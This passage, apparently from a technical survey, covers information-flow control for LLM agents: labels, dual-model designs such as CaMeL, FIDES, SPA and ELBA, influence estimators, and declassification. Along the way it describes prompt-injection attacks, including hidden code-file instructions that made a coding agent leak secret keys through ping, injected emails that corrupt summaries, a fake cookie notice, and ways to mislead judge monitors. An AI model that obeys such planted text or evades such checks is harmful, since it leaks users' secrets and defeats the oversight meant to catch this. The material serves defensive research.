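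A tracker also misses an explicit flow if the call bypasses the policy engine or the policy overlooks a way for data to leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out but allowed `ping`, a network test, without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them in the address that `ping` looked up, and the lookup carried them to the attacker's server. The flow was explicit, but the developers had not treated `ping` as a sink.

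### Corrupted text

The attacker may be able to mislead the user without redirecting the agent or learning any secret. Suppose Alex asks for a summary of the inbox, and the stranger's email contains an instruction to report, falsely, that Priya has withdrawn the sales figures. If the model includes this claim in its summary, neither policy blocks it, because the model makes no forbidden tool call and Alex is allowed to read everything in the conversation.

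Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague on Slack. A quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary, so the emails cannot influence which tool the planner calls or who receives the message. But an email can still contain an instruction to return an empty summary. If the quarantined model follows it, the planner sends the corrupted summary to the right person, as the user asked.

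A company could require the message text to be trusted as well. That would block the corrupted summary, but also every accurate summary of outside mail, because any summary inherits the emails' untrusted label. Alternatively, the company could allow the message but show the reader its untrusted label. The reader would then know to check the text against the original emails, though the label would not identify which sentence is false.

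## Estimating which inputs shaped a model's output

Any word a model reads may affect any word it writes, so simple tracking blocks even the reply telling Marco to wait for the official release. If the orchestrator could establish that Priya's message did not affect the reply, it could give the reply a lower label and send it.

Researchers have tried asking a model which inputs it used, removing inputs to see whether the output changes, and measuring the influence of inputs inside the model. Asking is the easiest, but the model's reply is still a declaration, and an attacker may have misled the model.

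### Asking the model which sources it used

Many assistants already cite sources for their answers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes between a correct citation, where the source supports the claim, and a faithful one, where the model used the source to produce the claim. A reader can check whether a citation is correct by opening the source, but can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful. Labels need faithful citations. If the agent takes a number from Priya's message but cites a public press release that also contains it, the citation is correct but a label based on it is wrong.

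Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the faithfulness of citations with a method from Wallat and colleagues (2025). A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage per sentence. The researchers then copy four words from the answer into a passage the model did not cite and ask again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

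The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. The added words caused these changes, because without them the model would have received the same prompt and given the same answer. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did about as badly, so learning to answer correctly did not teach them to cite faithfully. All four models are small, with seven billion parameters each, and the largest current models may do better.

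An attacker might exploit a model's tendency to cite sources whose wording resembles its output. Suppose a stranger's email repeats phrases from a trusted company notice. A reply based on the email will also resemble the notice, so the model may cite the notice. A policy engine that relied on the citation would treat the stranger's text as trusted.

### Removing inputs and scoring the answer again

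*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to test whether documents influenced a model's answer without asking the model. The model answers using all the documents. Code then leaves out the documents with the most restrictive labels and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the rest. If the answer is still about as likely, it did not depend on the omitted documents.

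Let x be the question, y the answer and C the set of documents. For a candidate label L′ below the join of all the documents' labels, let C|L′ be the documents with labels at or below L′. The code accepts L′ if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ.

U is the negative of the answer's perplexity. Perplexity is higher for texts to which the model assigns lower probability, and it is 2 if every token (a word or part of a word) has a probability of one half. The tolerance λ sets how much less likely the answer may become. The code starts from the full join and moves down the lattice until no lower label passes. If it ends with several incomparable labels, the application chooses one.

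After the agent has read Priya's and Marco's messages in Alex's mailbox, the join is {Alex}. The code can test the lower label {Alex, Marco} by leaving out Priya's message. A reply telling Marco to wait is probably still likely without it, so that reply passes the test. A reply containing the sales figures becomes very unlikely because the model would have to guess them, so that reply keeps the label {Alex}.

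Siddiqui and colleagues also built a version that keeps the documents out of the prompt. It predicts the next token twice, once with the language model alone and once by looking up similar passages (nearest neighbours) in the documents, and then mixes the two predictions:

p = γ · p_documents + (1 − γ) · p_model.

Leaving out a document changes only the first term, which takes little compute to recalculate. This version needs one extra model call per question, while the prompt-based version needs another call for each label it tests.

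The researchers compared both versions with introspection, in which the model itself names the influential documents. They used three tasks:

- **Invented personal records.** Each of 64 questions came with 14 documents, and each document had its own label. The method had to find every minimal combination of documents that could answer the question, out of about 16,000 possible combinations.
- **News articles.** The 3,465 questions concerned pairs of trusted and untrusted articles on similar topics. For 647 of them, the answer did not need the untrusted article.
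- **Agent conversations.** In 40 handwritten conversations, an agent searched the web, email or a calendar. In half of them, the answer did not need the untrusted result.

| Task and score | Llama 2 model | Prompt-based | Nearest-neighbour | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records: exactly the right labels | 7B | 85.9% | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Records: exactly the right labels | 70B | 85.9% | 57.8% | 12.7% |
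| News: label lowered where possible | 7B | 56.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| News: label lowered where possible | 70B | 39.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agent: label lowered where possible | 7B | 85% | Not reported | 45% |
| Agent: label lowered where possible | 70B | 95% | Not reported | 80% |

Removal clearly beat introspection on the records, where many combinations were possible. The gap was much smaller on the agent task with the larger model, but that task has only 20 conversations in which the label could be lowered. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and introspection improved with model size, so the introspection scores probably understate what a current model could do.

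The test conditions also helped the removal method. On the records and the news, it scored the correct answer supplied with the dataset instead of one the model had written. The method's accuracy depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between the two tasks. A company would have to tune λ on its own data, usually without knowing the right labels.

### Regenerating the answer from the retained documents

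The estimate can leave out a document that shaped the output. On the news task, this happened in 23% of the cases where the smaller model's label was lowered. If the orchestrator attached the lower label to the original answer, each error could release a secret or mark untrusted text as trusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues therefore discard the original answer, run the model again on only the documents at or below the new label, and return the new answer. Suppose the code wrongly determines that a reply quoting the sales figures did not need Priya's message. The second run does not include her message, so the model cannot copy the figures from it. The same holds if an attacker has manipulated the estimator, because ordinary code controls which documents the model receives.

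A wrong estimate then makes the answer worse instead of leaking secrets. On the agent task, the researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct text. Regeneration changed this score by less than 0.03 when the label could be lowered, but leaving out the untrusted document lowered it by more than 0.3 when the answer needed that document.

The new label is sound only under certain conditions:

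- **The documents' own labels must be correct**, as in all enforced tracking.
- **The second run must exclude everything derived from the removed documents.** An agent's conversation also contains its earlier replies and notes. If one of them quotes the figures, it must carry Priya's restriction and disappear along with her message.
- **Only the new answer may take effect.** If the orchestrator has already sent the first draft, regenerating it achieves nothing.

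Even then, the guarantee covers only what the new answer says, not the decision to release it. The code makes that decision by comparing the original answer with the remaining documents, and the original answer may depend on a secret. Suppose the agent drafts either a harmless acknowledgement or a detailed warning, depending on Priya's figures, and only the acknowledgement passes the test. Marco would then learn something about the figures just by receiving a message. Regenerating the answer does not remove this implicit flow.

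### Hiding text before each tool call

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to every step of an agent's run. Before the model writes a tool call, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the call needs. Code joins the labels of those parts and hides every part of the conversation whose label is not at or below the join. The model writes the call from what remains, and the policy engine checks the call against the joined label. If the policy forbids the call, the system asks the user.

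Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is a separate language model that reads the conversation, divided into numbered regions, and names the relevant ones. It relies on a model's account, but not on the agent's explanation of its own past decision. The second has the agent draft a message, then uses a small open model to estimate how much each region affected the draft. It combines the small model's attention values, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, with a measure of how sensitive the prediction is to those values. A small neural network, trained on 40 labeled AgentDojo cases, turns these numbers into a yes or no for each region.

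On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. In one office task, RTBAS did not track a possible injection because it was in text the user had written, which the labels marked as trusted. The attack results are weak evidence of the screeners' accuracy, because hiding text and checking the policy protect the agent even when a screener picks the wrong regions.

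The screeners' errors prevent the agent from completing some tasks. Compared with an undefended agent, task completion under attack fell by less than 1% with the judge and by 3% with the attention screener. Without an attack, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. On the Slack tasks, the agent completed only 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener, because many of these tasks require acting on content from an untrusted website. The test skipped forbidden calls instead of asking a user, who could have approved the calls and allowed the agent to complete some of the failed tasks.

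The researchers wrote 37 test cases for accidental leaks, covering shopping, payments and flight booking. A good system should ask the user before sending private data that the task needs, and otherwise proceed without asking.

| System | Asked unnecessarily | Failed to ask when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| Ask before every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
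| RTBAS with the judge | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS with the attention screener | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

The system hides whatever the screener leaves out, so a failure to ask does not mean that data leaked. The booking may fail, though, because the card number is missing.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each call's label named exactly the right kinds of private data. The judge was right for 70.0% of calls and the attention screener for 57.3%. The simple join, which assumes that every call leaks every secret in the conversation, was right for 56.7%, so the attention screener barely improved on it by this measure. Either screener roughly doubled the running time and cost of a banking task.

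### Measuring influence inside the model

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an input influenced the output, not just whether it did. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Geometric information flow (GIF) makes small random changes U to the embeddings of one passage and measures how much the next output token Y reveals about those changes. This quantity is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is zero if the changes have no effect on the output.

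Calculating it exactly would take too long for a large model, so GIF replaces the model with a simpler one that reacts almost identically to very small changes. This gives the score

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ | The size of the random changes |
| J | How the model's internal state responds to a change in the passage |
| W | How the internal state determines a score for each possible next token |
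| F | How changes in those scores affect the tokens' probabilities |
| I | The identity matrix |

In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the score does not understate the true flow, apart from an error that becomes negligible as τ approaches zero. The proof therefore concerns tiny changes around one prompt, so it does not show what would happen if Priya's message were missing or contained different figures.

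When the model gives one next token almost all the probability, F is close to zero, and so is the score for every passage. This may happen at each digit when a model copies a sales figure from Priya's message, even though a different figure in the message would have produced different digits. A low score alone therefore does not justify removing her restriction.

GIF ranks the input tokens by influence and leaves the decision to another component. To test the ranking alone, the researchers measured the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that came from the planted instruction or the private data, both of which are marked in the benchmarks. They then scored how well this share separated runs with a violation from runs without one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

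| Benchmark | GIF | Attention method from RTBAS |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection through MCP tools) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (privacy leaks in web tasks) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

These are averages over six open models, and on one of them the attention method beat GIF on AgentDojo. On a sample from all three benchmarks, GIF scored 0.91, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.87 when asked to name the influential tokens. Asking GPT-5.5 worked fairly well but cost about nine times as much as using GIF.

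In a real system, malicious tokens are not labeled in advance, and the user may want to send private data. A language model therefore read the top-ranked passages and allowed or denied each action. This matched or nearly matched a judge that read the whole run, and used up to 73% fewer tokens. The final decision still depends on a model's judgment, although GIF's ranking does not.

GIF needs access to a model's internals, which companies usually do not provide for their commercial models. Štorek and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could supply the ranking for one with 120 billion with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the proof does not apply to the larger model, which is the one that acted, because it bounds influence only within the small model.

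### Tracing values through prompts and tool calls

Code can also check whether values from the inputs appear in the output. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records whether each value in a tool call came from the user's prompt or from a trusted or untrusted tool result. This works well for values that an agent copies, such as an email address. But agents also routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, as Cai and colleagues point out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, notes that text can cause unsafe behaviour by influencing a decision, even if none of its content appears in the resulting action. For example, the stranger could persuade the agent to delete a meeting with a tool call that contains only details from Alex's own calendar.

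Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, studied how often an input visibly affects a model's output. Programs often build prompts from a template with placeholders, such as "Translate to French: {user_query}". The researchers collected 9,083 placeholder–output pairs from 4,154 Python files. A language model filled in plausible values, generated the outputs and classified what had happened to each value, from copied word for word to absent. By this classification, 13.2% of the placeholders had no observable effect on the output. The share rises to 15.4% when it includes cases where the model refused or lacked the information or tools to use the value.

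The other 85% left some trace, so even a perfect filter of this kind would remove only a minority of labels. Xu and colleagues tested the classification on 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, such as running generated code. Human reviewers judged that in 110 of the pairs, an attacker who controlled the placeholder could reach the operation. The filter classified 41 of the 353 pairs as safe, two of them wrongly. In at least one kind of error, a system prompt had subtly shaped the style of the generated code without appearing in it.

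Treating every placeholder as influential would have produced 243 false alarms. The filter reduced them to 204 but missed two real flows. Adding a second model that read the program's code reduced the false alarms to two but raised the missed flows to 14. That may be acceptable for a tool that helps programmers find flaws, but a policy engine that removed labels on this basis would let those flows through.

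The classification also describes an output that the model produced from an ordinary value. A model may ignore a customer's name in a prompt when the name is "Maria Lopez" but not when an attacker has entered an instruction in the name field.

### Attacks on the estimator

An attacker who knows that a system estimates influence can also try to manipulate the estimate. In the same email, the stranger can instruct the agent to forward Priya's message and tell a judge model that the email is irrelevant to the next action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a model used as a monitor remains vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead it, and that attackers can combine separate attacks on an agent and its guard. Methods that measure influence without a judge are harder to manipulate with plain-language instructions, but an attacker could still search for wording that steers the agent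 while keeping the measured influence low. The benchmark injections used to test GIF were not designed to evade measurement in this way.

The damage from a successful deception depends on how the system uses the estimate. If the system only relabels the existing output, the forwarded message goes through as if Alex had requested it. In RTBAS, the same deception makes the code hide the stranger's email before the agent writes its next call, which removes the planted instruction along with its label.

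Even with regeneration, an attacker can disrupt the agent's work. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can add distracting text that prevents the code from finding a lower label. The agent then leaks nothing, but Alex's replies remain blocked.

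## Keeping untrusted and secret data out of the planner

The context label rises because the planner's model reads restricted data. If the orchestrator keeps that data away from the model, the label stays low, and nobody has to estimate what influenced the next call. The agent can still use the data if the planner refers to it by name and a second model, without tools, reads it.

### The dual-model pattern

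*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses tool calls. The quarantined model reads any text an outsider could have written. It has no tools, and Willison assumes that an injection may take it over at any moment. The orchestrator, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two models.

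Suppose Alex asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the email and assigns it the name `$VAR1`.
2. The orchestrator fetches the email and stores the text under that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
4. The orchestrator inserts the text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the orchestrator to display `$VAR2`, and the summary appears on Alex's screen.

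The privileged model sees only the two names. If the email contains an instruction to delete Alex's mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. The privileged model must not see the summary either, because the quarantined model may copy the instruction into it. Willison makes one exception and lets the privileged model see an answer from a fixed list of categories, because ordinary code can check that the answer is on the list.

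Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The displayed text can also deceive the user. For example, it could ask Alex to paste encoded text into a website in return for a funny picture, when the encoded text contains private mail.

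Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap, which *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates with an example. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, so an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

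The quarantined model's answer can also contain secrets, so hidden values need labels too. In his formal study of agents, Dongol assumes the attacker can choose how the answer depends on everything in the query. If the orchestrator passes the stranger's email and Priya's message to the quarantined model together, the email can make the model put the sales figures into its answer.

### CaMeL: a program written in advance

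CaMeL (short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, adds those labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees none of the data that the program will process.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
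3. When the program needs information from free text, it calls the quarantined model like a function. It can specify the form of the answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value, which record its sources and permitted readers. A value derived from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, the arguments and their capabilities. It allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

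Suppose Alex asks the agent to summarise the three emails in the mailbox and send the summary to Priya. In this version of the example, Marco copied Priya on his question, so she may read all three. The program could look like this:

```
mails = read_emails(number=3)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", mails)
send_message(to="Priya", message=summary)
```

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
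|---|---|---|
| The recipient, "Priya" | Alex's request | Everyone |
| `mails`, taken together | Priya, Marco, the stranger | Alex, Priya |
| `summary` | Priya, Marco, the stranger | Alex, Priya |

A company might require that the recipient come from a trusted source and be allowed to read the message. This call meets both conditions, but in the basic loop the trusted-action policy would block it because the planner's model would have read the stranger's email before making the call.

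If Marco had not copied Priya, only Alex would be allowed to read the summary, and CaMeL would block the send. Hiding a secret from the planner stops its restriction from spreading to unrelated calls, though the secret itself stays just as restricted. If Alex also asked the agent to tell Marco to wait for the official release, the program would contain that sentence as fixed text from Alex's request, so CaMeL would send it. The basic loop blocks it once the model has read Priya's message.

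In Bob's case, the source of the extracted address is the meeting notes. A policy that requires a trusted recipient therefore blocks the document from being sent or prompts the user to approve the address.

The company that runs the privileged model never receives the tool results, which improves privacy. Reading text is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model may be enough, and it might run on the user's own computer. However, someone must write and maintain the policies.

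A program written in full in advance can also be checked before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite set of states and checks every path against rules about the order of steps. For example, a company's security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, after using time and model calls on the earlier steps. CaMeLoT detects it before the program runs and returns the path that breaks the rule to the privileged model, which can repair the program. No tool has run yet, so this feedback contains no text from an attacker's email.

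### FIDES: hiding only what would raise the label

CaMeL's planner receives no tool results. The planner in FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, chooses one step at a time and receives every result that would not raise its context label.

When a tool returns a result, code compares the label of each part with the context label. If the part's label is at or below the context label, the part enters the conversation. Otherwise, the code stores the part in a variable with its label and shows the model only the variable's name. In a list of emails, the planner might see the senders' verified addresses but only variable names for the message bodies. The context label therefore stays the same.

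For the summary, FIDES makes three calls:

1. `read_emails(number=3)`
2. `query_llm(prompt="Summarise these emails", input=#read_emails_0)`
3. `send_message(to="Priya", message=#query_llm_0)`

Names that begin with # are variables, and `query_llm` is the quarantined model. Before each call, code replaces each variable with its stored value and label. The policy engine then receives a call with a trusted decision, a trusted recipient and an untrusted message. The company can allow this combination. It never occurs in the basic loop, because every part of a call there has the context label.

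CaMeL and FIDES do equally well on this task. FIDES has an advantage when a harmless part of a result helps the planner choose the next step, such as a verified sender address that shows which message to open. FIDES can also inspect a variable, which brings the hidden text into the conversation and raises the context label. Later results with the same label can then appear openly, because hiding them would no longer keep the context label lower.

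Kolluri and colleagues found that planners cause needless policy violations because they are not given the policies. Their version of FIDES, called Prudentia, gives the planner the label of its current context and the policy for each tool. Before the planner inspects a variable, it must give a reason and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

When a system hides only some of the data, the planner can make decisions based on incomplete information. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change the password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates, which were trusted, and hid the subject lines. In some runs the planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the payment's subject line. This violated no policy, but the subject line might have shown that the payment was harmless.

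In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid untrusted data from the planner but not secret data. Confidential text entered the planner's conversation, and the policy engine checked it before a tool sent anything. With this setup, Priya's message would still raise the context label and block the polite reply to Marco. The method can hide secrets in the same way, but they did not test how well the agent would then work.

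### When the next step depends on the data

Hiding works best if the planner can choose all its calls without knowing what the data says. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it for every possible state of the data. Let D be the set of possible states, and let S(d) be the set of sequences that solve the task in state d, leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

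⋂ S(d) over all d in D is not empty.

The summary task meets this condition because the same three calls work whatever the emails contain. Suppose instead that Alex asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event only if one of them contains a meeting request. No single sequence of calls works both with and without a request, so this task is data-dependent.

If FIDES hides everything, the planner cannot solve this task, because it can have the quarantined model look for a meeting request but the answer goes into another hidden variable. If the planner inspects the emails instead, the context becomes untrusted and the trusted-action policy blocks the event, even when the request is genuine. FIDES can also reveal just a yes or no from the quarantined model, but the policy must then accept one bit of untrusted data.

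CaMeL's planner can write a condition into the program before anyone reads the emails:

```
if ask_quarantined_model("Does an email ask for a meeting?", mails):
    set_event(...)
```

The interpreter reads the answer and follows the matching branch. An email cannot add calls to the program, but it does determine whether this call runs. A strict integrity policy that tracks conditions would block the event because untrusted text triggered it. A looser policy lets any stranger put a meeting in Alex's calendar, which may be acceptable given what Alex asked for.

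Branches do not help when the data itself specifies the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find an email from the boss and follow the instructions in it. The planner cannot list every possible instruction in advance. If it reads the email to learn the task, it must treat text from the mailbox as a command.

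Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo by what a planner needs to solve them:

| Setting | Fixed calls, no model needed to read hidden text | Fixed calls, with a quarantined model | Calls depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

About a fifth of all the tasks are data-dependent. Many of the banking tasks, such as paying a bill, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

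Chow and colleagues cite a more favourable analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. It found that an ordinary program could do 81% of the tasks and that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret text while the program ran. None required a new plan based on untrusted content. The two analyses use different definitions. The WebArena analysis counts a program with branches written in advance as fixed, whereas Costa and colleagues count the calendar task as data-dependent. The WebArena result also assumes that every website offers a complete, trusted set of functions, but most do not. Researchers chose the tasks in both benchmarks, so neither shows how often people ask agents to act on what an email says.

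Planning every branch becomes difficult when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner wrote programs without seeing the screen. The programs contained on average 41 function calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. They had to handle events such as a closed browser, a failed click or a cookie notice, and roughly half of each program did not run. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen.

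### What hidden text can still change

Even when hidden text cannot add a call, it can change the values passed to the planned calls. For example, an instruction in the stranger's email can corrupt the summary for Priya, and the planner cannot detect this because it never receives the summary.

Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation and exclude it from what their web agent protects against. In their example, a dishonest seller's product description persuades the agent to buy a counterfeit. The user asked for a purchase and the program contains one, so the attacker only has to influence which product the agent chooses.

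False data can also select a branch of the program. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Browser tasks routinely involve cookie notices, so the program already contained instructions to find and click one. The quarantined model returned the position of the fake notice, and the click took the agent to the attacker's website. Labels offer little protection here because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. It may close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious page.

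### SPA: memory across requests

An agent that remembers earlier results can carry an attack from one request to another. *SPA* describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account and a planted instruction. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay it. The planner may follow the planted instruction if it reads the stored invoice. Even if the planner doesn't read the invoice, the agent may still pay the attacker's account.

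SPA calls its planner once per request. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, such as calling a tool, querying a quarantined model or choosing a branch. Before any step runs, code propagates confidentiality and integrity labels through the plan, including both sides of each branch. A step inside a branch inherits the condition's label. If this check fails, the request ends and the planner cannot revise the plan.

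After a successful run, SPA stores each result's value, label and description. The description gives the value's format, the purpose of the step that produced it and what the value means. The planner wrote the purpose and meaning before any tool ran, so the invoice cannot alter them. On Tuesday, the new planner sees only the description and can write a step that retrieves the invoice. The account number keeps its untrusted label, so the check rejects the payment if the payment tool requires trusted data. The check would then also stop the user from paying a genuine invoice this way.

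To test this, the researchers split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests. They used the small model GPT-5.4-nano and planted the injections at the start of each sequence.

| Version of SPA | Original tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Split tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| With label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
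| Without label checks, but with stored values shown to later planners | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

The completion figures are for runs without an attack. When an earlier request had stored a suitable result, later plans retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. The shares fall to 80.1% and 73.4% when cases with no suitable stored result are included. Descriptions are therefore usually enough for the planner to reuse data it has never read.

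Planning in advance accounts for nearly all the measured security, since few attacks succeeded even without label checks. The remaining 0.2% corresponds to about two runs, and AgentDojo counted two travel runs as successful attacks although SPA had rejected their plans. But the test was weak on delayed attacks because, as the researchers acknowledge, the injections were not designed to take effect in a later request. Showing the stored values to later planners, which should make such attacks easier, raised the success rate only to 0.6%.

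The label checks prevented the agent from completing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise do. They stopped about 53% of runs on the original tasks, typically because untrusted data would have gone into a tool that required trusted input. SPA applies one integrity requirement to all of a tool's arguments, so if its message tool required trusted input, SPA would reject the summary for Priya even though Alex had named her as the recipient. FIDES can set separate requirements for the recipient and the message, and the researchers suggest a similar refinement for SPA.

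### Language-based agent control: subagents with tools

A quarantined model cannot call any tools, even harmless ones. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead lets a subagent keep its tools after it reads untrusted data, but checks each tool call against the subagent's current label.

In ELBA, a model writes a program in Haskell, whose types can specify what effects a program may have. Before the program runs, a type checker rejects it if it contains an operation that the permitted type doesn't allow, such as writing directly to a file. A program that passes can call the model again with new data, and each such call starts a subagent under the same rules or stricter ones.

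ELBA tracks labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library. When a subagent reads data, its label changes to reflect the source, and tools check that label before they act. The library can run the subagent separately and return its answer as a sealed value. The main agent can pass this value to a tool without reading it, so the main agent's label does not change. In this design, a quarantined model is a subagent whose rules allow it no tools. Garby and colleagues make the same point about their language, in which a program can create separate conversations as needed instead of relying on a fixed pair of models.

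Separate subagents could answer Alex's mail. The main agent starts one for each message without reading any of them:

| Message | Subagent's label after reading it | What the subagent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's sales figures | {Alex, Priya}, trusted | Thank Priya |
| Marco's question | {Alex, Marco}, trusted | Tell Marco to wait for the official release |
| The stranger's email | Everyone, untrusted | Read public pages, but not send mail as Alex |

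The reply to Marco now passes because the subagent that writes it has never read Priya's message. Separate subagents don't help if a reply needs information from both messages, since one subagent would have to read both and would acquire the stricter label.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. The two systems used different policies, which may explain some of the gap.

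Both systems resisted every standard AgentDojo attack, even with policies off, so these attacks did not test the label checks. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a subagent's whole prompt with the planted text whenever it received any, so it carried out the attacker's instructions. They ran 735 such attacks on each model.

| ELBA | Attacks resisted, out of 735 | User tasks completed, out of 735 |
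|---|---|---|
| Policies off | 425 to 621 | 494 to 558 |
| Policies on | 735 | 294 to 351 |

This is stronger evidence for the label checks than SPA's results, because the checks stopped every forbidden action even with the attacker controlling the subagent. The checks also blocked legitimate work, and the agent completed fewer than half of the tasks. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its subagents make additional model calls after reading data.

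## Declassification and endorsement: who may lower a label

SPA and ELBA fail many tasks under label checks because restricted data stays restricted, whatever the agent does with it. Users often want some of that data to reach a new reader or influence an action, so someone must lower its label. Declassification deliberately lowers a confidentiality label so that more people may read the data. Endorsement deliberately raises the trust level of data from an untrusted source. This also lowers the data's label, because untrusted lies above trusted in the lattice.

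### Why labels have to come down

Without exceptions, the agent could never ask Marco to wait once it had read Priya's message. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) describes three ordinary programs that noninterference forbids because they have to release something about a secret. A statistics program publishes the average of a list of secret salaries. A shop reveals information once the customer has paid for it. A login page tells a visitor that a guess was wrong, which reveals a little about the password.

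Adding a command that lowers labels is easier than stating what outsiders still cannot learn once a program may use it. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate the problem with a deliberately naive rule that accepts a program if, for any two runs with different secrets, either the runs look the same to outsiders or one of them declassifies something. Under this rule, a program could release one harmless value and leak everything else. An agent product would follow the same rule if a single approval by Alex unlocked all outgoing mail for the rest of the run.

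The naive rule passes a basic test called conservativity, which requires a program without declassification to satisfy noninterference. But it fails another test, non-occlusion, which requires that a permitted release never hide another leak.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort definitions of declassification by four questions. The examples below apply them to agents.

| Question | Example of a rule | What the rule alone does not prevent |
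|---|---|---|
| What may come out? | The agent may reveal four digits of a card number per purchase | An attacker chooses different digits each time |
| Who may release it? | Only Priya may release her sales figures | Priya releases more than she meant to |
| Where may it leave? | Documents may leave only through a tool that removes customers' names | The agent sends a secret without names through the tool |
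| When may it leave? | The figures may go out after their official publication | The agent also sends unpublished remarks from the same message |

Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that logs four digits of a card number with each purchase. This is harmless if the digits are always the same four. If an attacker can choose which digits are logged, four purchases reveal the whole sixteen-digit number, even though each release followed the four-digit rule.

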